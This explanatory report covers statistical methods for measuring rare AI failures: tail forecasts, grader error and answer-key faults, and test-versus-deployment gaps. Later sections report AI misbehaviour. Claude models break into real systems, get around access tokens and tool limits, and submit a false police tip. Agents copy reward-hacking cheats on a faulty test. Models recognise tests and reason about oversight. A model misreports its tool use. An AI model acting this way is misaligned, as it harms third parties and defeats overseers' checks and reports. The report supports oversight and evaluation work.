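If the method had no bias, about half its forecasts would be too low. Only 34% were too low in the experiments on dangerous answers, and 24% for single misaligned choices. Jones and colleagues also used the forecasts to choose between two models for writing attack prompts, a cheap one that could write many and an expensive one that could write fewer. The choice was right 79% of the time when it made a large difference, but these forecasts also tended to be slightly too high, and the overestimate grew with the range of the forecast.

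Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) explain in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that the fitted line rises too fast because the method treats the most dangerous prompts as more common than they usually are. For example, it treats the highest-scoring of 1,000 test prompts as a one-in-1,001 prompt. The share of all prompts that score higher does average 1/1,001, but the line uses the logarithm of that share, and averaging the logarithm gives about one in 1,780. The error is much smaller for the tenth-highest prompt, which the method treats as one in 100 and whose logarithmic average is one in 105.

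A second cause of high forecasts is that the method fits rarity as a function of score and then solves for the score. Unless the points lie exactly on a line, this always gives a higher forecast than fitting score as a function of rarity.

Schwarzer and Niekum calculate the bias for a test of 44 prompts and a deployment of 891. Even if the true tail is perfectly straight, the average forecast is too high, at a level that would be correct for a deployment of about 2,400. They also derive corrections that remove this bias exactly, but the random error remains because ten scores from a small test can't determine a line precisely.

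A bend in the tail adds another error, which can make the forecast too high or too low. If the scores follow a bell curve, a line through the one-in-100 and one-in-1,000 points reaches 5.4 standard deviations at one in a million, but the true value is 4.8, so the forecast is too high. If the tail bends the other way, with scores rising faster and faster as prompts get rarer, the forecast is too low. A developer therefore can't treat the usual overestimate as a safety margin.

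### When a group of prompts is missing from the test

The most serious error arises when the dangerous prompts are of a different kind from those in the test. Suppose that in the worked example, one prompt in 10,000 is in a rare dialect, and the model fails on half of its replies to those prompts. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing none of them, while a deployment of 100,000 would contain about ten. If the test missed them, the forecast failure rate for the worst prompt would be 0.083, but the true failure rate would be at least 0.5.

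The tester would see nothing wrong, because the ten highest scores could lie on a straight line that described only the common prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that a better curve wouldn't help. If a model's scores on common prompts carry little information about its scores on rare ones, no method that uses only the common prompts can forecast the rare ones. The concentrated model from the start of the report is the extreme case, because if a test misses its bad prompts, the forecaster has nothing to extrapolate from.

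Jones and colleagues used a single set of instructions to produce all the prompts for a question, so the prompts were probably more alike than those from millions of different users. Missing groups may therefore have been less of a problem in their experiments than they would be in practice.

Schwarzer and Niekum tried the forecast on prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT. They counted a reply as a failure if it began with an offensive word, because they could calculate the probability of that exactly. They tested eleven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters. For all eleven, the forecast probability of failure for the worst prompt was too low.

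In one example, they fitted the line to scores from 250 prompts and forecast the highest probability among 2,050 others. The actual highest was 0.032, about 63 times the forecast. They chose this example for its large error, but eight of the 40 held-out sets of prompts had larger ones. The deployment was only about eight times the size of the test, so large errors can occur well before forecasts extend to billions of queries.

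An offensive first word is a mild failure, and the prompts all came from one collection. Still, these are the only forecasts described here that anyone has checked on prompts written by real users, and they were too low, which is the dangerous direction. Jones and colleagues found that forecasts tended to be too high on machine-written prompts, but developers can't rely on that tendency.

### Training a model to fail predictably

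If the forecaster can't be fixed, a developer might change the model so that the forecasts are accurate. Schwarzer and Niekum do this by fine-tuning. At each step, they randomly split a large set of prompts into a small test and a large simulated deployment. They use the test to forecast the highest scores in the deployment, then adjust the model to reduce the squared error between the forecast and actual scores.

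A model can also become predictable by becoming worse. In one trial without safeguards, the forecasts improved greatly while the highest failure probability rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main method therefore ignores any adjustment that would work by raising a prompt's score. A separate penalty discourages other changes in the model's behaviour.

The experiment used a game in which a small Qwen3 model holds a secret password and users try to extract it. About 0.3% of the prompts ended in strings that an automated search had found especially effective. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none of these, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one, so the setup deliberately made the original forecasts too low. Training reduced the forecasts' squared error on new passwords about 60-fold, which makes a typical error about eight times smaller. Correcting the forecasts without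 changing the model reduced the squared error less than sixfold, as did training the model directly to keep the password.

The forecast training also reduced the highest chance of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude. This makes the result less impressive, because an accurate forecast of such a low risk is unnecessary. Training directly against leaks reduced the risk by about as much, but afterwards the models gave normal answers to at most 9 of 16 ordinary prompts, compared with 14 to 16 after the forecast training and 15 for the original model.

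Some of the improvement also came from narrowing the spread of the scores, which shrinks the forecast errors without making the tail straighter. Schwarzer and Niekum estimated how much improvement would remain in a harder version of the game if the scores had kept roughly their original spread. By that estimate, their main method made the forecasts worse.

They therefore developed a gentler version that limits how far the scores can move or bunch together. On the toxic WildChat prompts, it reduced the squared error 3.2-fold, which made a typical error about 1.8 times smaller. Almost none of that gain came from squeezing the scores together. The forecasts improved for 33 of the 40 held-out sets of prompts, and the models still answered ordinary prompts normally. In the example where the forecast had been 63 times too low, the new forecast was within a factor of two of the correct value.

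The method also worked on a simulated agent that had to cross a grid without stepping on traps. It reduced the squared error 14-fold, but simply training the agent to do better at the task reduced it 15-fold. After the researchers added a correction to both sets of forecasts, the reductions were 52-fold with the forecast training and 26-fold with the task training.

Training against a measurement can teach a model to do well on the measurement alone. The risk score in the password game covers only the first token of a reply, so a model could have learned to leak the password later in the reply. The researchers checked for this by sampling 8,064 longer replies from a model with 4 billion parameters. Before training, 388 of them leaked the password, 170 of those only after the first token. After training, none leaked it.

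The largest model in the study had 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models have. A more basic limitation is that the final check used new passwords and prompts but no new kinds of prompt. The training sets contained the rare, effective attacks, and the model learned from them. To use this method on a group of prompts missing from the test, a developer must first find some examples from that group.

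## When the grader is wrong more often than the model

A test counts a failure only if the grader detects it. If a model fails on one query in ten, a grader that is right 99% of the time is accurate enough for most purposes. If the model fails on one query in 10,000, the same grader makes about a hundred times as many mistakes as the model.

Suppose a model produces a million outputs, and 100 of them are failures. The grader flags 90% of the failures (its *detection rate*) and 1% of the good outputs (its *false-alarm rate*).

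| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Good outputs | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

Fewer than one flag in 100 is a real failure. A tester who counted every flag as a failure would report a failure rate of about 1%, a hundred times the true rate.

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem at MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools. The company uses 21 graders, each a language model with written instructions for spotting one kind of failure, such as a factual error or excessive praise. On 2,482 invented test cases, the graders raised 4,002 flags, and the team judged only 24 of them correct. The team then softened the instructions, chose a grading model for each kind of failure, and made 16 of the graders repeat their check and flag a case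 only if every run agreed. This cut the flags to 88, of which 43 were correct. The false-alarm rate fell from about 7.6% to under 0.1%, but more than half the flags were still wrong.

### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

A tester who knows the grader's detection and false-alarm rates can work back from the share of outputs it flags to the true failure rate:

failure rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

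In the example, this gives (0.010089 − 0.01) / (0.9 − 0.01) = 0.0001, which is exactly right. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models that grade other models and adds a confidence interval.

In practice, the tester has to estimate the grader's rates by comparing its verdicts with human labels. If people label 10,000 outputs as good, the grader will flag about 100 of them, give or take 10, so the tester could easily measure a false-alarm rate of 0.9% or 1.1%.

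| Measured false-alarm rate | Estimated failures per 10,000 outputs |
|---|---|
| 0.9% | 12 |
| 1.0% | 1 |
| 1.1% | −10 |

Real calibration samples are often much smaller. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to GPT-5.4's judgments of whether pairs of reviewers' comments were similar. The model wrongly called 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs similar, so its true rate of false alarms could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 9%. That range may be narrow enough for measuring something common, but it would be useless for measuring a failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

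Running the grader on more outputs doesn't remove this uncertainty, because it comes from the human labels. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the random error of the corrected estimate. By that formula, estimating the failure rate in the example to within 10% would take about 125 million human-labelled good outputs. Without the grader, people would need to label only about a million randomly chosen outputs.

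The same formula shows when a grader saves human work. If failures are rare, the grader's false-alarm rate has to be lower than the failure rate. For example, if 1 output in 10,000 fails and the grader catches 90% of failures, it saves work only if it flags fewer than about 1 in 12,000 good outputs.

Using a model as a grader often doesn't reduce the number of human labels needed, even when failures are common. Choi and colleagues had eight models judge one another's answers to multiple-choice questions, for 56 pairs of grader and model. The grader would have saved human labels in only six pairs, even under ideal conditions. In those six, it would have saved money only if each human label cost more than a certain amount, which ranged from 9 cents to $21.55 depending on the pair. On a second test, which included images, the grader saved no labels in any pair.

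A grader's overall accuracy can hide this. Claude Sonnet 5 graded 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but GPT-5.5 had answered 80.5% of the questions correctly, so a grader that accepted every answer would have been nearly as accurate. Using Claude Sonnet 5 would have taken about four times as many human labels as checking GPT-5.5's answers directly.

A tester may only want to know whether the failure rate is below some limit. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) converts such a limit into a limit on the share of outputs the grader flags. For a failure limit of 1 in 10,000, the grader in the example would have to flag less than 1.0089% of outputs, but it would flag 1% even if the model never failed. Over a million outputs, the difference is 89 flags, while chance alone makes the number of false alarms vary by about 100.

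Another method, PPI++, starts from the failure rate in the human-labelled sample and uses the grader's verdicts to refine it. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found it more precise than the standard correction. But if the human-labelled sample contains no failures, the grader's verdicts can't correlate with the human labels. PPI++ then gives the verdicts no weight and estimates a failure rate of zero.

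All these corrections also assume that the grader behaves the same way on the outputs under test as it did on the labelled sample. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines what happens when testers measure a grader's error rates once and reuse them for several models. In a comparison of two models on biology questions, reusing the rates made the more accurate model look worse, with an interval that excluded the true value. A grader can also change when its supplier updates it. At MagicSchool, one update cut the share of outputs that passed a factual-accuracy check from 97% to 11% in a day. A change that large is easy to notice, but in the example, a rise in the false-alarm rate from just 1% to 1.01% would double the estimated failure rate.

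### Failures that the grader passes

False alarms waste time, but someone reading the flagged outputs can recognise and discard them. Missed failures are among the outputs that passed, which usually nobody reads. Suppose the grader in the example actually catches only half of the failures. It then flags 10,049 outputs instead of 10,089, and a person who reads them all finds 50 failures but no sign that the grader missed another 50.

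Several model graders accept bad outputs more often than they reject good ones. In *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as graders, the best three accepted a wrong answer in 60–65% of their mistakes. *UDHRBench* (2026), which concerns human rights, compared four model graders with human labels. Three missed violations more often than they flagged acceptable replies, and ChatGPT did the opposite. The worst, Fanar, missed about 14 violations for each false alarm under one set of instructions, and its safety filter often blocked it from judging the bad replies. Failures were common in these tests. When failures are rare, even a lenient grader may produce more false alarms than misses, because it grades many more good outputs than bad ones.

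To measure a detection rate, a tester needs a collection of known failures, which is hard to get if the model rarely fails. Rohlfs and colleagues had to invent 570 severe failures, between 12 and 79 for each grader, and the revised graders caught them all. For a grader tested on only 12 cases, a perfect result is consistent with a true detection rate as low as 73.5%. The team also made the failures deliberately obvious, so the result is weak evidence that the graders would catch subtler ones.

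### Errors in the answer key

When a question has one right answer, the grader is often a program that compares the model's answer with an answer key, and the key can contain more errors than the model's answers. Vendrow and colleagues cleaned up 3,062 text questions from old benchmarks. They removed 310 as ambiguous, contradictory or otherwise flawed and corrected the answers to another 26, so about 11% of the original questions were faulty. On the 2,752 that remained, o1 made 13 mistakes, an error rate of about 0.5%. The researchers confirmed all 13 by hand.

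Of the 300 GSM8K questions in their sample, 27 were faulty. The paper's introduction gives the share as 5%, but its table implies 9%. The average model appeared to make 10.1 mistakes before the clean-up and 5.2 after it. The researchers may have missed some faults, because they inspected only questions that at least one model appeared to get wrong. They would not have inspected a question if every model agreed with a wrong answer in the key.

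The same problem occurs when newer models are tested on harder questions. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists examine 250 questions from four benchmarks on which OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had apparently failed every attempt. In 143 cases the question or its reference answer was at fault, and in another 95 the grader had rejected a correct answer. Only 12 were real mistakes by the model. One grading program gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the answer key had the equivalent √6P/18.

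Checking only the answers marked wrong can make a model look better than it is, because any wrong answers marked right still count as correct. But on two further benchmarks, the physicists checked questions whether or not the model had passed them, and the scores still rose. On one of these, CMT-Benchmark, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2% after they repaired 29 of the 50 questions and dropped one.

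*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems from specialists. GPT-6 Astra solved 49. The researchers had first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when the specialists rechecked those problems, they found subtle mistakes in their own solutions, and the model's answers were correct. The specialists had therefore made more mistakes than the model, which failed only one problem. No model solved that problem, which asked for the equation behind a plotted curve and, according to the researchers, involved some play on the terms in the question.

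Adding problems to such a test would reduce the sampling error but not the errors in the answer key. If the key is wrong on 1 question in 50 and nobody rechecks the disagreements, a model that never fails will appear to fail 2% of the time.

### Machine-checked answers

A program that calculates the right answer can have an error rate close to zero, which is why Kim and colleagues could measure such low failure rates on arithmetic. Most of the effort goes into writing suitable questions. Chandra and colleagues wanted to avoid a model grader, so they added specific values to problems whose answers would otherwise have been formulas. Each answer was then a number that a model was very unlikely to match by luck. After the final runs, they still found two problems that allowed more than one convention, and had to accept the alternative answers.

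Programs that compare formulas are less dependable. Of the 95 correct answers that graders rejected in the physics audit, 88 came from two benchmarks that used fixed rules for the comparison. These programs also can't judge whether advice is dangerous or whether a reply to a distressed student is appropriate. A program that checks only the final answer will pass a correct result reached by faulty reasoning.

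### Several graders

Suppose a million outputs contain 100 real failures, and a tester counts only the outputs that three graders all flag. Each grader has a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. If their mistakes are independent, the tester will count about 73 real failures and one false alarm, and will miss about 27 failures, compared with 10 for a single grader. But if 1 good output in 1,000 misleads all three graders, there will be about 1,000 false alarms.

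MagicSchool's panels run the same model up to five times, so they remove mistakes that vary between runs but keep those that the model repeats. The software stops as soon as one run passes the output, which keeps the number of runs low but means that one mistaken pass is enough to clear a real failure. Part of MagicSchool's improvement also came from changing what counted as a failure, since it newly instructed many of the graders to pass anything that was a matter of judgment. Using different models as graders should help with repeated mistakes, but not with a failure that all of them would pass.

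### Human review

People can read every flagged output and a random sample of the passed ones. In the example, they would find 90 failures among the 10,089 flagged outputs. If they also read 10,000 passed outputs, they would probably find no failures, and by the rule of three the grader could have missed up to about 300. The failure rate would then be between about 0.9 and 3.9 in 10,000. If they instead read 20,000 randomly chosen outputs, they would find about two failures.

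This method doesn't require anyone to know the grader's error rates. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested a related method with several model graders that made many of the same mistakes. The estimates remained valid because people checked outputs chosen at random, and better graders only reduced the number of checks needed. But the tests used about 500 to 1,500 human labels. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a random sample of that size would usually contain no failures.

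By dividing their reading between flagged and passed outputs in the most efficient way, reviewers could estimate the failure rate in the example to within 10% from about 170,000 outputs instead of a million. The grader would first have to screen about 4 million outputs to flag enough of them. More than three quarters of the outputs the reviewers read would be ones the grader had passed, and they could expect to find only about one failure among those.

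They would also have to be extremely accurate. If they wrongly marked 1 good output in 1,000 as a failure, they would report about 130 false failures among those passed outputs, so someone would have to check every failure they reported. Vendrow and colleagues compared 100 of their revised questions with another team's expert corrections. The two sets disagreed on one question, where an expert had accidentally replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

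Some outputs are too difficult for most people to review. Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of their 50 problems, and estimate that a typical one would take a world expert up to about a day. At a day per answer, checking 10,000 outputs that the grader passed would take one expert about 40 working years.

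## Failures missed because use differs from the test

A large test with an accurate grader can still give a failure rate that doesn't apply to real use. Suppose a model fails on half of all requests of a certain kind. If one test prompt in 100,000 is of that kind, the failure rate in the test is 1 in 200,000. A test of 10,000 prompts then has about a 5% chance of producing a failure. But if one real request in 100 is of that kind, the failure rate in use is 1 in 200.

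Besides receiving different requests, a model in use may work on much longer tasks than it did in testing, see what other agents are doing, or treat its situation as real, whereas it would have recognised a test as a test.

### Requests that the test lacked

A small test may leave out a group of requests by chance, as in the earlier example of a rare dialect. But a new model also receives requests that nobody has made before, because people will try new tasks on it if it is more capable than the old one.

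In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers tested how well old requests predict a model's failure rates after release. They had three recent GPT-5 models write a new final reply to each of 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. They then compared the rates of several kinds of failure, such as deceiving the user about the use of tools, with those in ChatGPT after each model's release. The WildChat rates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for rates based on recent ChatGPT conversations. Old requests therefore still gave useful predictions, at least for failures common enough to count, but they would not reveal a failure that only a new kind of request can cause.

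The largest prediction error for GPT-5.4 came mainly from differences between the test software and ChatGPT's. In a failure that the researchers call calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had done a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They estimate that if the software had matched, the largest remaining error for any kind of failure would have been about 2.5-fold. A model can therefore fail at very different rates in testing and in use, even when it receives the same requests.

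Some users also reword a harmful request until the model complies. Suppose each wording has an independent 1% chance of getting past the model's refusals. A test that tries one wording of each request will measure a failure rate of 1%, but a user who tries 100 wordings of a request has a 63% chance of success. A real user may do better, because each refusal gives some clue about what to try next. Angell and colleagues found with Phi-4 that rewording a request can make a failure far more likely.

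Replaying old conversations can't fully reproduce this behaviour. The users in those conversations were responding to an older model, and the new model writes only one reply, so users can't try again. OpenAI's researchers found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but they were predicting average rates, which a few determined users would hardly affect.

### Errors in long tasks

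An agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time can still fail often on long tasks. If its errors are independent and it corrects none of them, it has a 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37% chance of finishing a 1,000-step task without an error, and a 74% chance of finishing a 300-step one. OpenAI's researchers say that a typical agent's task can involve hundreds of tool calls.

These figures change a great deal if the agent corrects its errors, or if the errors cluster:

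| Errors in a 1,000-step task | Chance of finishing with no uncorrected error |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 steps, independent, none corrected | 37% |
| Same, but the agent corrects 90% of them | 90% |
| Same average rate, but errors come in runs of ten | 90% |
| Rate rises steadily from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000 | 14% |

An agent can often correct a programming error, because it can run the code and see that it doesn't work. But it can't take back an email or restore a deleted file that had no backup. Correction therefore improves the success rate more than it reduces the risk of serious harm.

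If the same number of errors come in runs of ten instead of singly, more tasks finish without an error, but each task that goes wrong contains many. Errors can also cluster because one makes the next more likely, for instance when an agent builds on a false assumption. The error rate then rises during the task, as it did in the long factual answers described earlier, and a test of short tasks will underestimate it. A failure that depends on 500 steps of history cannot occur in a 50-step test, however many times someone runs it.

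OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company trained for long tasks. When some staff began using it, new kinds of failure appeared that earlier tests had missed. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole tasks, and then restored limited access.

OpenAI attributes part of the risk to persistence, because a model that keeps trying has more opportunities to do something unwanted. Persistence also helps an agent correct its errors. An agent that tries another approach after a command fails may fix a bug, but it may break a rule if the command failed because the agent lacked permission.

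### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use. OpenAI's researchers looked for signs that GPT-5.2 recognised tests. They asked a separate copy of the model whether a conversation was real or a test. They also had monitors check GPT-5.2's written reasoning for statements that it was in a test and for *metagaming*, which here means reasoning about how people oversee its work.

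The table compares real and simulated ChatGPT conversations with safety tests for scheming and reward hacking. Scheming means a model secretly works against its developers, and reward hacking means it cheats to pass an automated check.

| | Real use | Simulated use | Scheming tests | Reward-hacking tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copy says "test" | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99% | 100% |
| Reasoning mentions a test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.80% | 1.20% |
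| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.87% | 76.03% |

The separate copy relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Some of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

These figures measure recognition, but its effect on behaviour is much harder to estimate. Suppose GPT-5.2 behaved perfectly whenever it recognised a test, and otherwise failed as often as it does in use. If it recognised only the scheming tests that it mentioned in its reasoning, the measured failure rate would be about 73% of the true one. If it recognised every test that the separate copy could identify, the measured rate would be about one ten-thousandth of the true one. The first assumption may be too optimistic, because a model's written reasoning can leave out things that affect its behaviour.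 The second is probably far too pessimistic, because a model that can identify a test when asked may not think about it while working. The two estimates are too far apart for a tester to correct the measured rate.

A model can also behave worse because it believes it is being tested. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. When Anthropic changed a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still took offensive actions. A mistaken belief that it was in a simulation therefore can't fully explain its behaviour.

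The UK's AI Security Institute had similar difficulty interpreting incidents in its own tests. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the institute was not yet sure when an agent had understood that its actions were real.

### Agents that copy each other

Testers usually run one agent at a time, but in use agents often read and build on each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied how this affects cheating. Agents received programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the faulty test.

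When agents based on gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16, with a shared record of the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round. The record labelled code as accepted if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Suppose each agent in a team of 16 has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting to cheat on its own. The chance that at least one does is about 1.6%. If 94% of the others then copy it, about 1.5% of all agents will cheat on average, which is 15 times the rate a tester would measure by running agents alone. Nearly all the cheating would occur in a few teams, so a test of 50 teams would have a 45% chance of including none of those teams.

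Some models were much more easily influenced than others. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. With one accepted cheat in the record, the share of gpt-4.1 agents that cheated rose from 9% to 86%, and the share of gpt-5.6-terra agents that cheated rose from 17% to 58%.

Catching the cheats only partly solved the problem. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, and nearly all of them were labeled "rejected" in the record. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record copied it. Warnings from honest agents worked better when nobody had accepted the cheat. When one agent had cheated and none had given a warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after two. When a cheat had been accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

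Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But on a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so how much cheating spreads depends on the task.

The experiments are less informative about how often cheating starts. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, and every problem contained a test that only a cheat could pass. Part of the cheating in teams also came from a sentence in the instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. With an empty record, 30 of 68 single agents cheated after reading that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that hadn't read it. A tester who left out such a routine sentence could get a very different failure rate, even without any copying.

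### Claude's actions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) gives examples of failures on real websites, some run by American government agencies. Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, and got around access tokens and fees to reach data. They also used link-shortening services to avoid limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal.

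In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders, and on July 18, 2026, the model filled in a form there. According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), it wrote "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area" and left the name and contact fields blank.

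The police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them on October 7, more than two months later. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they then found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators.

Anthropic found most of these cases by reviewing old transcripts, which no grader had checked for such failures. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, explains that the review began in July with cybersecurity tests, in which models weren't supposed to have internet access. Anthropic later widened it to other runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, looking first for severe incidents and then for milder ones.

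Rijo also points out that the report doesn't give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed or the share of runs affected. Readers therefore can't calculate a failure rate. Even with those numbers, the rate for randomly chosen web pages wouldn't apply to ordinary users, who rarely ask an agent to make up its own task on a site that collects tips about murders.

### Tests built from real conversations

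Developers can make a test more like real use by building it from records of use. OpenAI's researchers call this *deployment simulation*. They take a random sample of recent conversations with an existing model, remove the last reply from each, and have the new model write a replacement. A grader counts the failures. After the release, the researchers apply the same grader to the new model's real conversations and compare the two failure rates.

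They did this for four GPT-5 releases, using about 1.3 million conversations. For GPT-5.4 they fixed their predictions before looking at the results, although they had updated the method after the model's release. Across GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the predicted failure rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the observed rates.

The simulation also correctly predicted whether a failure would become more or less common in 12 of the 13 cases where the rate changed by at least half. OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that caused failures in the past, got 7 of the 13 right.

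A much simpler forecast, which assumed that each failure rate would be the same as the previous model's, predicted the size of GPT-5.4's failure rates about as well as the simulation did. The simulation was closer for 11 of 20 kinds of failure, and was no better overall. It had a clearer advantage on rates that changed by at least half, which are the ones a developer most needs to forecast. It was closer for 8 of those 11.

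Because the researchers used the same grader before and after release, the comparison can't reveal the grader's mistakes. If the grader misses half the failures both times, the prediction will match the observed rate, and both will be half the true rate. The sample also left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with file attachments and users who had opted out of sharing their data.

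The method is harder to use for agents, because their results depend on websites, files and other people's systems. Letting an unreleased model act on the real ones could cause the harm the test was meant to predict, as happened with the false tip. The researchers therefore had GPT-5.4 simulate the tools, giving it the original conversation, the relevant code and examples of past tool results. Another copy of GPT-5.4 then tried to tell the simulated runs from real ones. It mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, about as often as it would have by guessing, compared with 11.6% when the simulator lacked the extra information.

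The size of the sample still limits what the test can find. OpenAI calculates that 100,000 conversations have a 95% chance of containing at least one failure if the true rate is about 0.003%, or 1 in 33,000. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million. The researchers suggest using importance sampling here too, by sampling risky conversations more often and correcting for the oversampling. They acknowledge that this wouldn't be enough if the failure depended on a new ability that old conversations didn't bring out.

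### Monitoring after release

Users send far more queries than any test contains. If OpenAI gave a new model 1% of ChatGPT's June 2025 traffic for a week, the model would receive about 184 million messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million messages would happen about 18 times. If a grader able to catch the failure found no cases, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 1 in 61 million.

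The difference between tests and real use is the statistical case for *staged release*, in which a developer gives a model to a few users first and then to more. The early users' requests are real, their tasks can be any length, and the model has fewer cues that it is being tested. But the first users may not be typical. OpenAI's own staff, for example, probably use a long-running model differently from the public.

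Someone or something also has to notice the failures. OpenAI's study included 1.3 million conversations, fewer than the number of messages ChatGPT received in a single minute in June 2025. If a developer grades only a random sample of replies and finds no failures, the upper limit it can put on the failure rate depends on the size of that sample, not on how many replies the model has written.

Developers can scan many more transcripts if they first use a filter that takes little compute. Anthropic's initial scan for break-ins covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four incidents. It missed the fourth because it overlooked a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. This second scan found the same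 four incidents and no others as serious.

The scan is good evidence that such incidents were rare in Anthropic's records, but four known cases are too few to show how reliable it was. Finding all four is consistent with a true detection rate as low as about 40%. We also can't treat four in 481 million as a failure rate for ordinary use, because the transcripts came from internal tests and training, and all four incidents occurred in hacking exercises from one supplier.

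Reports from outsiders can reveal failures that a developer's monitors miss, but only if the people affected recognise them. The operator of one link-shortening service contacted Anthropic about Claude's use of it. The Philadelphia police, however, had a false tip in their records and didn't know that a model had written it.

A staged release can limit the number of failures, but it reveals a failure only after it has happened, which is too late if the failure must not happen even once. At a failure rate of 1 in 100 million, the week at 1% of traffic would have an 84% chance of including at least one failure. Even a week with no failures would be consistent with about 43 failures a day once the model received all of ChatGPT's traffic. To keep the chance of any failure in a year below 1%, the rate would have to be under about 1 in 96 trillion.

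Monitoring can still prevent harm if it stops an action before it takes effect. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier for the company's tests, which labels each action as allowed or suspicious. If a model tries to escape the test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Rijo reports that, according to Anthropic, the company's new tools blocked every case described in the October report. Anthropic already knew about those cases, so the result is weak evidence that the tools would block new kinds of failure.
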